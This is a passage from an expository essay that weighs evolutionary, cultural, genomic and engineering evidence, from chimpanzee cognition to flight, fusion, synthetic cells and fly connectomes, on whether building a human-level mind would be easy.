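3. So a small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can produce an enormous gain.
4. So engineers who can build a chimpanzee-like mind will need only a little more work to reach human level.

The biological change was small in that most of the known differences are of degree, although there may have been thousands of them. The gain in ability is obvious when comparing the two species, but less obvious when comparing individuals. No chimpanzee could build a reactor, and neither could a person who had to work out all the physics and metallurgy alone.

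A small change can also be hard to find. Suppose an engineer knew that changing one DNA letter in a genome of three billion would help, but didn't know which one. Each letter has three alternatives, so there would be nine billion changes to test. If two letters had to change together, there would be about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> combinations. The inference therefore works only for engineers who have a chimpanzee-like mind to start from and a better way of finding the right change than trying them all.

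### Yudkowsky's cake and icing

Yudkowsky makes the inference in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which is mainly about how fast an AI could improve itself. He uses human evolution as evidence that better minds are not steeply harder to make.

If improvements in intelligence had become much harder to make, each stage of human evolution should have taken much longer than the one before. In Yudkowsky's rough chronology, our ancestors took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative that walked upright, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million years to get from there to us. He admits these markers are arbitrary, but thinks brain growth also looks steady or slightly accelerating. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which could hide some increase in difficulty. Yudkowsky sees little room for this, because mutations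 that help only slightly usually disappear before they can spread.

The mathematics he uses also helps to explain why human brains still resemble chimpanzee brains. A mutation that gives its carriers an advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. Many mutations can spread at once, but one that is useful only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. In the roughly 300,000 generations since our line split from the chimpanzees', only about 340 such changes could have spread one after another. That is enough time for many separate adjustments, but not for a new organ whose parts depend on thousands of earlier steps.

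Yudkowsky also argues from energy use that improvements in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

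He is almost certain that these improvements account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because selection can enlarge an organ quickly and would have needed much less time if a larger brain had been enough. This argument is less convincing, because a larger brain needs a richer diet and makes birth more dangerous, so brains might have grown slowly even if size mattered most.

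Yudkowsky calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence". He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach ours, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and under two million more to reach us. He concedes that the two stages might take engineers equally long if they were far better than evolution at the first and only slightly better at the second, but he sees no evidence for such an odd pattern.

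### Why chimpanzees did not keep up

If human and chimpanzee brains differ so little, one might expect chimpanzees to have a good part of our abilities. Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss this puzzle in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of posts mostly from 2008. Yudkowsky imagines a conversation set before humans existed, in which a sceptic predicts that if hominids become good at trading ideas, chimpanzees will be 95% as good.

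Yudkowsky suggests that humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees because one improvement led to another. Perhaps the ability to model other minds helped our ancestors to model their own, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, where anyone who could outwit the rest had an advantage. He offers this only as a guess, and says that fossils can't show the order of events. If he is right, the human advantage came from a long series of changes that never started in chimpanzees. An engineer who copied the first change would not automatically get the others, because they were worthwhile to our ancestors as apes living among rivals.

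Hanson emphasises that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another. Chimpanzees couldn't copy an important change to our ancestors' brains, so the gap could keep growing even if each change was modest. People, by contrast, imitate one another's inventions. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much any single change achieved.

### Starting without a chimpanzee brain

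The small changes that separate human brains from chimpanzee brains would be of little use to engineers who had nothing like a chimpanzee brain to add them to. About 99% of the time since the first neurons evolved had passed before our line separated from the chimpanzees', and the changes in the last 1% built on what had already evolved. Similarly, a programmer might add a feature to an operating system with ten lines of code, but only because other people had already written the ten million lines it depends on.

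Yudkowsky accepts this. He says evolution has a very long head start, and his argument about icing concerns people who have already reached the level of *Homo erectus*. The objection doesn't make the last step any longer, but it makes building a mind from nothing look much harder than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests, because it places nearly all the work before the comparison's starting point.

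Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, divided the history of nervous systems into three stages of about 300 million years each: from the first neuron to worms, from worms to "dumb vertebrates", and from those to us. He compared these stages with thirty-year steps in technology, which had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. By analogy, truly smart machines should have arrived by 2010. On this scale, the six million years since our split from chimpanzees correspond to about seven months of engineering, and the whole history of nervous systems corresponds to ninety years. The last step is therefore short only for engineers who have already done the work that corresponds to the earlier history.

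### Moravec's paradox

Moravec also noticed that computers were worst at what people find most natural, such as seeing, hearing, using language and common sense. By 1978 one program had beaten the chess master David Levy in a serious game, and another could do calculus. Yet Moravec estimated that vision programs ran 100,000 times slower than a vertebrate's visual system. He pointed out that large parts of our nervous system do this work.

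Computers often do well at tasks people find hard and badly at tasks people find easy, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them. Abstract reasoning is recent and we do it badly, which is why it impresses us. The longer evolution has worked on an ability, therefore, the harder it should be for engineers to reproduce.

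Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines can learn by trial and error), takes a similar view of animals. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that no animal can go to the Moon or make semiconductors, so anyone who wants to reproduce human intelligence should ask what makes people different. Sutton answered that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface". He sees the foundation as the ability, shared by squirrels and people, to predict what will happen and to learn from the results of their actions.

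Both could be right, because a difference can matter enormously and still take little work to add. But Sutton's estimate is only an expert's impression, and his other estimates suggest a thicker veneer. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks large language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

The evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox has exceptions. Moravec's list of things computers did badly includes language, which evolved long after vision. Programs also learned to classify photographs well in 2012, years before they could hold a decent conversation. Researchers also pay more attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, than to tasks that are easy or hard for both.

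Even as a rule of thumb, the paradox is a problem for the argument about cake and icing. Computers did algebra before they could find a cup on a table, so engineers evidently don't have to add abilities in the order that evolution did. Patel remarks that AI can solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can, but lacks the continual learning that all mammals have. If machines can have some of our most recent abilities without the older ones, the short time between chimpanzees and humans doesn't show what engineers will find hard at the end, which might be matching the abilities of a squirrel. A machine that reasons therefore looks easier to build than the evolutionary record suggests, and one that can do everything an animal does looks harder.

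### What evolution selected chimpanzees for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a 2018 essay about how suddenly AI will advance. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for making technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge, which require other skills. So it would not be surprising if some simple changes made them much better at science, because nothing in their history rewarded those changes.

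Christiano added that what selection favours can change quickly. A group benefits enormously from intelligence that lets it conquer the world, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. Once selection began to favour cleverness and shared knowledge, our ancestors could improve quickly at abilities that had never been selected for. AI developers, by contrast, will try to make every system useful, so he expects usefulness to grow more steadily.

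A reader defending this view gave the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of other mathematics and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra alone would show a sudden leap, but the physicist had been improving steadily at other mathematics.

If Christiano is right, chimpanzees are a poor guide to what a brain like theirs could do, because nobody has selected them for reasoning. That makes useful machines look easier to build, since a system with no more resources than a chimpanzee's brain might reason quite well. But his view also weakens the claim that a small change to an animal-level mind brings an enormous gain, because a machine that developers had selected for reasoning from the start would already have some of the benefit that our ancestors got all at once.

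Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that, whatever selection favored, it produced humans by adding fairly few genes to an ape. Some small addition to chimpanzee-like abilities must therefore make a mind far more general. Christiano's objection doesn't refute this, but it offers a reason why the addition had such a large effect, and that reason may not apply to machines.

### Ngo's doubts about the objection

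In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) divided Christiano's objection into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. Ngo was 50% confident that they would. He focused on culture because intellectual work depends so much on absorbing and extending what others know.

Ngo argues that chimpanzees have good memories and social skills but hardly any of the skills that culture requires, such as language, imitation and teaching. Parrots can pronounce words, but they have no simple language of their own either. He considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

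| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What it would mean for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful until a species is near human level in other skills. | 40% | Adding the missing skills early would gain little, and the benefit would come late and quickly. |
| It would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly. | 45% | Anyone who aims at these skills could take a shortcut that evolution missed. |
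| It is too complex for a species whose other skills are below human level. | 15% | The other skills have to come first, and culture might then follow fast. |

Only the explanation in the middle row fits Christiano's objection well. Something would have to make culture's value rise steeply for it to be less useful below human level, and Ngo suggests that accurate copying does. Suppose people learn a skill from one another in a chain. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, the first failure comes on average at the tenth learner. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore preserve a skill for many more generations.

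One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Each skill might have its own threshold, so the number of skills a species can hand down could still grow smoothly. Ngo thought this was a good point, but replied that accuracy probably matters more when one skill builds on another. If a technique has ten stages and a learner must get every one right, the chance of success is 35% at 90% accuracy per stage, 60% at 95% and 90% at 99%.

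Ngo also doubted that evolution would have missed something so useful for so long. Language is hard to evolve because a listener benefits from honest information more than the speaker does, but every kind of altruism faces the same difficulty. Chimpanzees and other animals help one another anyway, often beginning with relatives, and language could have started the same way. Still, he found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees some useful cultural skills. Nobody has tried this, so the estimates in the table are guesses, as Ngo says himself.

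Ngo's second question is whether people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI systems, and he was only 30% confident that they will. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Ngo also suspects that nobody who had seen only animals without culture would have predicted how much culture could do for them. Modern developers choose a task for a neural network and let training determine its internal details, so if the task rewards the wrong thing, training can miss a valuable ability, as evolution did.

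The reader who gave the physicist example replied that evolution never selected for anything like science, whereas developers check whether their systems are useful and can change course if they are not. That is an advantage, and Ngo acknowledges that developers also have humans to imitate. But checking for usefulness helps only if developers can recognise a promising change before it produces useful results. If Ngo is right about this, the last step could be small and still take a long time to find, which makes building minds look harder.

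### Culture instead of individual brains

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks humans have succeeded because of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he collected cases of intelligent, well-equipped people who failed to survive where others lived comfortably. In one case, ice trapped John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846, and all 129 men eventually died of cold, hunger and disease. Inuit families had the same kind of brain as the sailors, but they could hunt and raise children in the region because they had knowledge the sailors lacked.

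Patel put Henrich's argument to Sutton using the example of seal hunting. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and process the meat so that it won't poison anyone. Nobody could work this out alone, so the young have to imitate their elders, perhaps making small adjustments that later generations inherit. Sutton agreed, but still considered such imitation "a small thing" on top of learning by trial and error.

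Henrich has also argued that a population can lose technology without any change to its brains. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and over the following millennia its people stopped making bone tools and catching fish. In Henrich's model, a small isolated population has too few highly skilled people for others to learn from, so difficult techniques gradually deteriorate. Other researchers dispute this and think the Tasmanians may have given up fishing because getting other food was a better use of their time.

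Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates how much difference culture makes. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

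An update to a brain and a generation of natural selection are not really comparable units, and the one in 10,000 is only an illustration. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still be much faster than natural selection. On Pope's account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, and the sudden gain came when what they had learned no longer died with them. The learning procedure, the rule by which a brain improves from experience, had already been powerful for a long time.

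### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If culture made most of the difference, young children who have absorbed little of it should not be far ahead of apes in general reasoning. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated.

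| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tasks overall, and much better at using a tool (74% against 23%). The children did much better at learning from others. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, rather than simply becoming more intelligent in every way.

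The comparison has some weaknesses. Many of the apes were years older than the children, and a child of two and a half still has most of its mental development ahead, so a tie at that age doesn't mean adults would tie. Frans de Waal and other primatologists also objected that the experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks.

Any attempt to infer the past from living people has a further problem. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that people have been evolving for about ten thousand generations in surroundings that culture had already changed. Children may therefore be good at imitation because culture gave good imitators an advantage, rather than culture having started because children were good at imitation.

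### The ability to sustain a culture

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because something has to explain why humans have so much of it. Chimpanzees have traditions too. Some communities crack nuts with stones and others don't, even where both have nuts and stones. But these traditions hardly ever build on one another. Giving a chimpanzee access to human culture isn't enough either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her with their infant son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word.

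Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. He suspects that even they wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years, because they can't represent the concepts it requires. He also grants that no human brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity by itself. Since brains and culture each need the other, nobody can assign, say, 30% of the gain to brains and 70% to culture, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

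Culture makes part of the engineers' work easier. If most of the gain came from accumulated knowledge, evolution had to add less to an ape's brain than achievements like nuclear reactors suggest, and people can give a machine much of that knowledge in writing. But a machine that matched only the unaided human brain would, like Franklin's sailors, lack knowledge it needed. To use the knowledge people gave it, a machine would still need whatever Gua lacked. To do what human societies do, it would also have to extend that knowledge, which is harder than absorbing it. If the missing ability came from a few changes to the brain, adding it might be quick, but nobody has yet identified those changes. The timing of evolution doesn't show whether the step was easy, because it could have depended on extraordinary luck at some point in the last six million years.

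## Whether understanding something makes it easy to build

Suppose researchers identified the changes that turned an ape's brain into a human one and could explain what each does. Many people expect that building a mind would then be routine. Whether they are right depends on what the researchers had understood.

### Three things one might understand

There are at least three candidates:

- **How a finished mind works:** how an adult recognises a face, chooses her words or knows that a dropped cup will probably break.
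- **How a brain is wired:** which neurons connect to which.
- **The learning procedure:** how a brain improves from experience.

Engineers who understood a finished mind would still have to reproduce everything in it. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as statements that a computer could reason with. By his death in 2023, the project had taken around 2,000 person-years, and Cyc was still far short of a child's common sense. Everybody who worked on it knew that dropped cups break, but there were far too many such facts to write down.

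An engineer with a complete wiring diagram of a brain might be able to copy it without knowing why it works, much as a hobbyist can build a radio from a circuit diagram. To copy a human brain, she would have to make or simulate about 86 billion neurons and find out what the diagram leaves out about them.

The learning procedure might fit on a few pages. But a program that contained only the procedure would know nothing, so the engineer would also need a fast enough computer and something for the program to learn from. This is close to Turing's plan for a child machine. The claim that a mind is easy to build once understood is most plausible for this kind of machine, because it would learn most of what it needs to know, but the claim still assumes that there is a compact procedure to understand.

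### How much design fits in a genome

The human genome has 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, slightly more than a compact disc. Everything a person inherits through DNA has to fit within that limit, including the design of the liver and the toes. Much of the genome probably does nothing useful. In 2014 Chris Rands, Gerton Lunter and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves only 8.2% of it, which would leave about 64 megabytes.

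The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the size of the genome with the size of the brain in 2019. A human brain has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so a full list of the connections would take:

10<sup>14</sup> connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

That is about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold, so the genome can't contain a wiring diagram of the brain, only rules for growing a brain. A roundworm's genome could contain a complete diagram. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which would take about 63,000 bits to list, and its genome can hold 200 million bits.

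Zador argued that most of what animals can do comes from evolution rather than from their own learning. Foals stand within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt without lessons. The inherited rules for wiring a brain must therefore produce circuits that work with almost no experience and that make an animal quick to learn the particular things it needs. He also suggested that the genome's small size may be an advantage, because rules that short can't record every detail and have to capture what is useful in general.

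In 2024 Zador and several colleagues compressed the connection strengths of trained artificial neural networks by several orders of magnitude, to imitate the limited capacity of a genome, then rebuilt the networks from the compressed version. Without further training, the rebuilt networks sometimes did nearly as well as the fully trained ones. The networks did tasks like classifying pictures, so the result shows that short rules can store some inborn skill but doesn't show that they can store a general intelligence.

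One objection to the 775-megabyte limit is that DNA works only inside an egg cell, which already has the machinery to read it, and that chemistry does much of the remaining work. Similarly, an instruction to sort a list can be one line long because someone has already written the sorting routine. An engineer without the cell's machinery might need a much longer program.

This is true, but most of that machinery is far older than brains. Yeast has it too, so it is unlikely to contain much information about how to think, and an engineer may be able to replace it with something simpler.

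The environment supplies far more information than the genome. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye takes about ten minutes to send as many bits as the genome holds. Most of those bits are repetitive, but a child gets years of them. The limit therefore applies to inherited design, not to everything in an adult's brain. Engineers can give a machine experience too, so this doesn't put them at much of a disadvantage.

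Even a design of 64 megabytes or less could be as hard to guess as a long password.

### One learning procedure or a box of tools

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out with no useful knowledge and learns by a fairly simple procedure. Older structures such as the brainstem hold the inborn drives that steer this learning. A neuroscientist who studies an adult brain sees decades of learned content mixed with the procedure that produced it, so Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be much easier to build than the adult brain is to understand.

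He has guessed that once a program of this kind does anything impressive that existing AI can't do, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will make it far better than people at nearly everything. Few people have made a stronger claim that building such a program is easy once one knows how learning works.

An experiment on ferrets gives some support to the idea that a general procedure operates throughout the cortex. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that they had operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway to the auditory cortex. As adults, the ferrets responded to signals arriving by this route as light rather than sound, so the same piece of cortex can apparently learn to process either. But the ferrets saw less sharply than normal, which suggests that some of the cortex's inborn design is specialised.

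Robin Hanson has proposed nearly the opposite. He starts from single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need at any one time. The spare enzymes take a lot of resources to make, but they let a lineage adapt to new surroundings in small steps. He thinks human brains may have become general in a similar way, by collecting an extra-large set of mental tools that can be connected in many combinations. Each tool might be finely designed, but the set would have little overall structure, so there would be no single secret to discover. Engineers would have to keep collecting tools, and their machines would improve gradually, with an occasional jump when someone found an especially useful tool.

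Hanson points out that people can recover surprisingly well from brain damage, even from losing half the brain, and attributes this to the spare tools. But a general learning procedure could also relearn a lost skill in the remaining tissue, so this evidence fits both views. The size of the genome also fits both views, since 64 megabytes could hold one short procedure or a thousand tools of 64 kilobytes each.

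One critic replied to Byrnes that the core design of large language models is also simple enough to explain in about thirty pages, yet researchers needed many years to arrive at it. Evolution works by small improvements, each useful on its own, so the brain's procedure may combine something like twenty separate innovations. Even if Byrnes is right, engineers might find a few of them, get a mediocre machine, and still have a lot of work left.

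Someone countered by comparing the brain to a steam engine. People developed the modern engine through a series of cruder ones that all worked, but anyone who copies its parts one at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. If the same is true of the brain, engineers who copy it wouldn't get the series of working versions that evolution did, and the final stage could be as sudden as Byrnes expects. Neither analogy shows how long it would take to reach that stage.

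### Powered flight

Other technologies can help test whether understanding a natural example makes it easy to rival, and flight is the one most often used. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a revision of his essay on raw power, Moravec (1978) argued that if nature has evolved something, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. As in the earlier essay, he used birds as his example and identified engine power as what was missing.

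In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo compared the power-to-weight ratio of historical engines with that of bird muscle. Engines matched bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers first flew, in December 1903. He concluded that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

Kokotajlo also imagined a sceptic in the late 1800s who lists everything people don't understand about birds, such as how they soar without flapping and how they steer. The list would have been accurate, but people built aeroplanes anyway. He thinks many arguments about the brain's mysteries contain the same mistake. Evolution produces intricate and economical designs even where a crude one would work. For example, a brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy, so selection favours clever shortcuts that an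 engineer with plenty of electricity doesn't need. To show that AI is far off, a sceptic has to name a feature that is both necessary and hard to achieve.

The history of 1903 fits the claim about engines less well. On 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew, Samuel Langley's full-size aircraft crashed into the Potomac for the second time. Its engine was not much heavier than the Wrights' but produced 52 horsepower, more than four times as much. Moravec used Langley's steam-powered aircraft to show how hard flight is without enough power. But Langley's small, unmanned steam models had flown well in 1896, one of them for about a kilometre.

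The Wrights had better wings and much better control. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that they spent a lot of time studying birds, developed simple models of lift and built wind tunnels to test them. In 1901 they measured about 200 wing shapes, and in the autumn of 1902 they made at least 700 unpowered glides.

Kokotajlo's claim about the decade could be true despite this, because someone with a far stronger engine could have flown with a worse design. But knowledge can also make up for a lack of power. In 1979 Bryan Allen pedalled a very light aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, across the English Channel, even though human muscle, by Kokotajlo's estimate, has only about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle.

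People learned to fly without fully understanding flight. Ludwig Prandtl published his theory of how a real wing produces lift in 1918, fifteen years after the Wrights flew, and engineers still have no comprehensive theory of flapping. So although people matched nature here without much trouble, flight is a poor example of a job that became easy once somebody understood it.

### Nuclear fusion

Physicists understood fusion long before they could build a controlled reaction that released more energy than it took in. In 1939 Hans Bethe explained how stars shine by fusing hydrogen into helium. In 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, which released fusion energy without controlling it. The first controlled reaction with a net energy gain came in December 2022, 83 years after Bethe's explanation, when the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light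 at a small capsule of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules back.

Results have improved since. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, gives the record as 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light in April 2025, or 4.13 times the energy put in. An earlier test used the same physics and target design but produced only 2.4 times the energy put in. The laboratory attributes the difference to a higher-quality target and better delivery of the laser light.

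A power station is still a long way off. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so even the record shot returned only about 3% of that energy. In February 2026, the facility's director reported that increased damage to its optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*).

The main alternative is the tokamak, which holds hot fuel in place with magnets. Shankland wrote in August, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), that NIF was still the only machine to have produced net fusion energy. Shankland's employer, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, expected to start its own tokamak, SPARC, within months. Pacific Fusion has begun building a billion-dollar test reactor in New Mexico and aims to produce net energy by 2030, according to Heatmap News' *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a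 $1 Billion Test Reactor* (2026).

Bethe's theory of how stars work also left out much that engineers needed to know, including how fuel would behave in a tokamak, a machine very different from a star. In 1982 researchers found that the fuel in a tokamak suddenly starts holding its heat much better once it gets enough power. For more than forty years, nobody could reliably predict how much power that takes. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) describes a new model that can.

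Fusion is hard mainly because engineers can't use nature's method. Gravity holds a star together, which only works for something enormous. A cubic metre of the Sun's core produces less than 300 watts, about as much heat as three people at rest, and the Sun is bright because it is so large. A small reactor has to fuse its fuel much faster, so engineers use heavier forms of hydrogen that fuse more readily, and heat them to over 100 million degrees, compared with about 15 million in the Sun's core. They are copying what the Sun does by a different method, as the Wrights did with birds, but here the substitute is far more demanding than the original.

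### Cells from non-living parts

Biologists have known most of the main parts of a simple cell for decades. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) called it "now conceivable" to build a chemical system that copies itself and evolves, by combining existing work on its components. But biologists' knowledge of the parts was still incomplete a decade later. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues cut a bacterium's genome down to 473 genes, almost all of which it needed to live and grow well. The researchers didn't know what 149 of those genes did.

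In July 2026, twenty years after that proposal, Kate Adamala and her colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) describes how they made it:

1. They started with a hollow bubble of fatty membrane and put in DNA, a system for copying it, and a commercial set of 36 enzymes for reading it and making proteins.
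2. They filled other bubbles with food and with ribosomes, the large molecular machines that assemble proteins. A protein in the cell's membrane makes these bubbles fuse with it and release their contents.
3. They then had to make the cell divide, which is where earlier attempts had got stuck. Natural cells use an internal scaffold, the cytoskeleton, and nobody could get a synthetic cell to do the same. Adamala left the scaffold out. Instead, proteins crowd together on the membrane until it bends and splits.

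The shortcut worked, but it had a drawback. SpudCell's DNA comes in seven separate circles, and the cell has no scaffold to distribute them evenly. After five generations, only about 30% of the cells had all seven, as Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* reports.

SpudCell also can't make its own ribosomes, and no one has yet made a working ribosome from scratch. Each ribosome contains more than 50 proteins, and a bacterium uses about a third of its ribosomes to make parts for others. *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) reports that SpudCell's inability to make ribosomes may be why the cells break down after about five generations. The cells can't evolve a solution either, because the enzyme that copies their DNA makes too few mistakes to produce useful mutations. Adamala herself says the cells are not alive, and compares them to a Wright flyer next to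 a modern airliner.

According to University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026), SpudCell's genome has 90,000 letters, which would fit in about 23 kilobytes. The design looks this small only because ribosomes and much else are supplied ready-made, so the objection about counting only DNA is serious for cells. Adamala also says the techniques were so hard to explain that collaborators had to fly in and watch. They presumably already knew a lot about cells, but not how to use these techniques.

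### Why flight was easier

| | Powered flight | Controlled fusion | Living cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people understood the natural example | Only partly by 1903 | 1939 | Most parts by 2006, but not all |
| First artificial success | 1903 | 2022, in a laboratory | None yet. SpudCell divides, with help, in 2026 |
| What engineers left out | Flapping and feathers | A star's gravity and its slow reaction | The internal scaffold |
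| Main difficulty | Light engines and control | Doing at small scale what stars do by being huge | Making parts that all depend on one another |

Judging by the dates, how well people understand something doesn't seem to determine how easy it is to build. People understood stars in 1939 much better than they understood wings in 1903, yet the aeroplane was still far easier to build. Three other things seem to matter more.

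An aeroplane is easier to build than a cell partly because its materials matter less. It can be made of wood and cloth or of aluminium, as long as the wing has roughly the right shape. A cell's parts have to fit together at the scale of molecules, and small errors soon ruin it. If thinking is a kind of computation, a mind is more like the aeroplane in this respect, because the same program can run on very different hardware and a computer can copy it perfectly.

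Evolution needed something like a planet full of animals to find intelligence, but the result fits inside a skull and runs on 20 watts. Scale would therefore be a problem for engineers who had to repeat the search, but not for those who only had to run a finished design. The first group would be in much the same position as fusion researchers, who can't use a star's method without a star.

It also matters how much of the natural example engineers have to reproduce. An aeroplane has to fly, but it doesn't have to reproduce or heal itself as a bird does. A synthetic cell can also be simpler than a natural one, but to count as alive it has to feed, repair and copy itself all at once, and if one of these fails, the others eventually fail too. A machine can be intelligent without hunger or a heartbeat, so engineers can leave out much of what a brain does. But general intelligence covers a very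 wide range of tasks, and Byrnes and Hanson disagree about how many mechanisms it needs. On Byrnes's view, building a mind should be more like building an aeroplane, while on Hanson's it should be more like building a cell.

Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence about AI and says someone should investigate whether it was typical. The examples of fusion and cells suggest it wasn't, but three cases are too few to show what is typical, and people tend to pick the case that suits their argument.

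### Wiring diagrams

If engineers copied a brain's wiring, they would not need to know how many mechanisms intelligence requires, because the copy would include all of them. They already have wiring diagrams for two small animals.

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections among the roundworm's 302 neurons. A map of the fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, followed in 2024. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says that software traced the neurons in microscope images and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its errors. A map released in 2026 covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*.

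These maps show how many connections run from one neuron to another. According to Mineault, they leave out details such as the exact strength of each connection, how long a signal takes to cross it and the electrical properties of each neuron. Anyone who builds a simulation has to guess these values, measure them or adjust them until the simulation's behaviour looks right.

A brain simulation can work surprisingly well even when some of its details are guesses. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain, giving every neuron the same properties and setting the strength of all the connections with a single number found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed also became active. For a simple reflex, then, much of the necessary information is in the wiring.

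*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report from the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting, describes how Mason McGill and colleagues connected a map of the fly's nerve cord to a digital body. They linked each of the body's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons that run down from the brain became active in patterns like those in a live fly. Activating the same neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn.

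Realistic walking is weak evidence that a digital fly's neural wiring is correct. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached the roundworm's wiring to a digital fly's body. Roundworms have no legs, so they trained an additional neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The resulting creature walked very much like a real fly. They call this result biologically meaningless because the added network could produce good walking from wiring that had nothing to do with walking.

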